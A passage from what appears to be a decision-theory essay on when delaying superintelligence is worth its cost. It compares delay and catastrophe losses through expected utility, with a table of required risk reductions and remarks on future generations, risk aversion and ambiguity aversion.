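Knowing that a catastrophe is realistic isn't enough to decide whether to delay superintelligence. Suppose the loss from a delay would be 1/100 of the loss from a catastrophe. By the earlier formula for choices with danger on both sides, delaying has higher expected utility if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point, for example from 10% to below 9.1%, or from 2% to below 1.02%.

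How demanding this is depends on how much danger there is to remove. The table shows what share the delay must eliminate.

| Cost of the delay, as a share of the loss from catastrophe | Chance without delay: 0.4% | Chance without delay: 2% | Chance without delay: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | more than all of it | more than all of it | 90% |
| 1/100 | more than all of it | 49% | 9% |
| 1/1,000 | 25% | 5% | 0.9% |
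| 1/10,000 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.09% |

If the loss from the delay is 1/100 of the loss from a catastrophe, a supporter who maximises expected utility must believe that the delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least about one percentage point. The supporter must therefore also believe that the chance is at least about 1% without the delay, but need not think a catastrophe likely. Even a 10% chance would not be enough to justify the delay by itself, because if rival developers ignored the delay, it might lower the chance only to 9.8%.

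Showing that a catastrophe is a "credible possibility" by the British standard wouldn't be enough either. At a steady annual probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of catastrophe would take about a thousand years to reach 1%.

An opponent of the delay need only believe that it would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than about one percentage point. One opponent might put that chance at 0.5% and regard the worry as exaggerated. Another might put it at 30% and expect a delay to move the research to a less careful country. Both would vote against the delay, but the second might well support a worldwide ban. So someone can oppose the delay without considering an AI catastrophe unrealistic, or even unlikely.

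People with the same forecasts can also disagree because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose the ratio of 1/100 counts only people alive today. If future generations would lose 99 times as much as present people from a catastrophe, and nothing from the delay, the ratio falls to 1/10,000. The delay then has to lower the chance of catastrophe by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Attitudes to risk matter less. If the chance without a delay is 2%, someone who squares probabilities, as in Buchak's examples, would want the delay to lower it by about half a percentage point instead of one.

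The hardest cases are those where people don't know how well the delay would work. Suppose they are confident that the chance of catastrophe is 4% without a delay, but can say only that a delay would lower it by between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. If the delay would be 1/100 as bad as the catastrophe, the middle of that range, 1.55 points, favours delaying. Someone averse to ambiguity would count on a reduction of only 0.1 points, which is too small to justify the delay, and would carry on. The same attitude would favour the delay if the uncertainty were mainly about the danger of carrying on, so being wary of unreliable probabilities is not always a reason for precaution.
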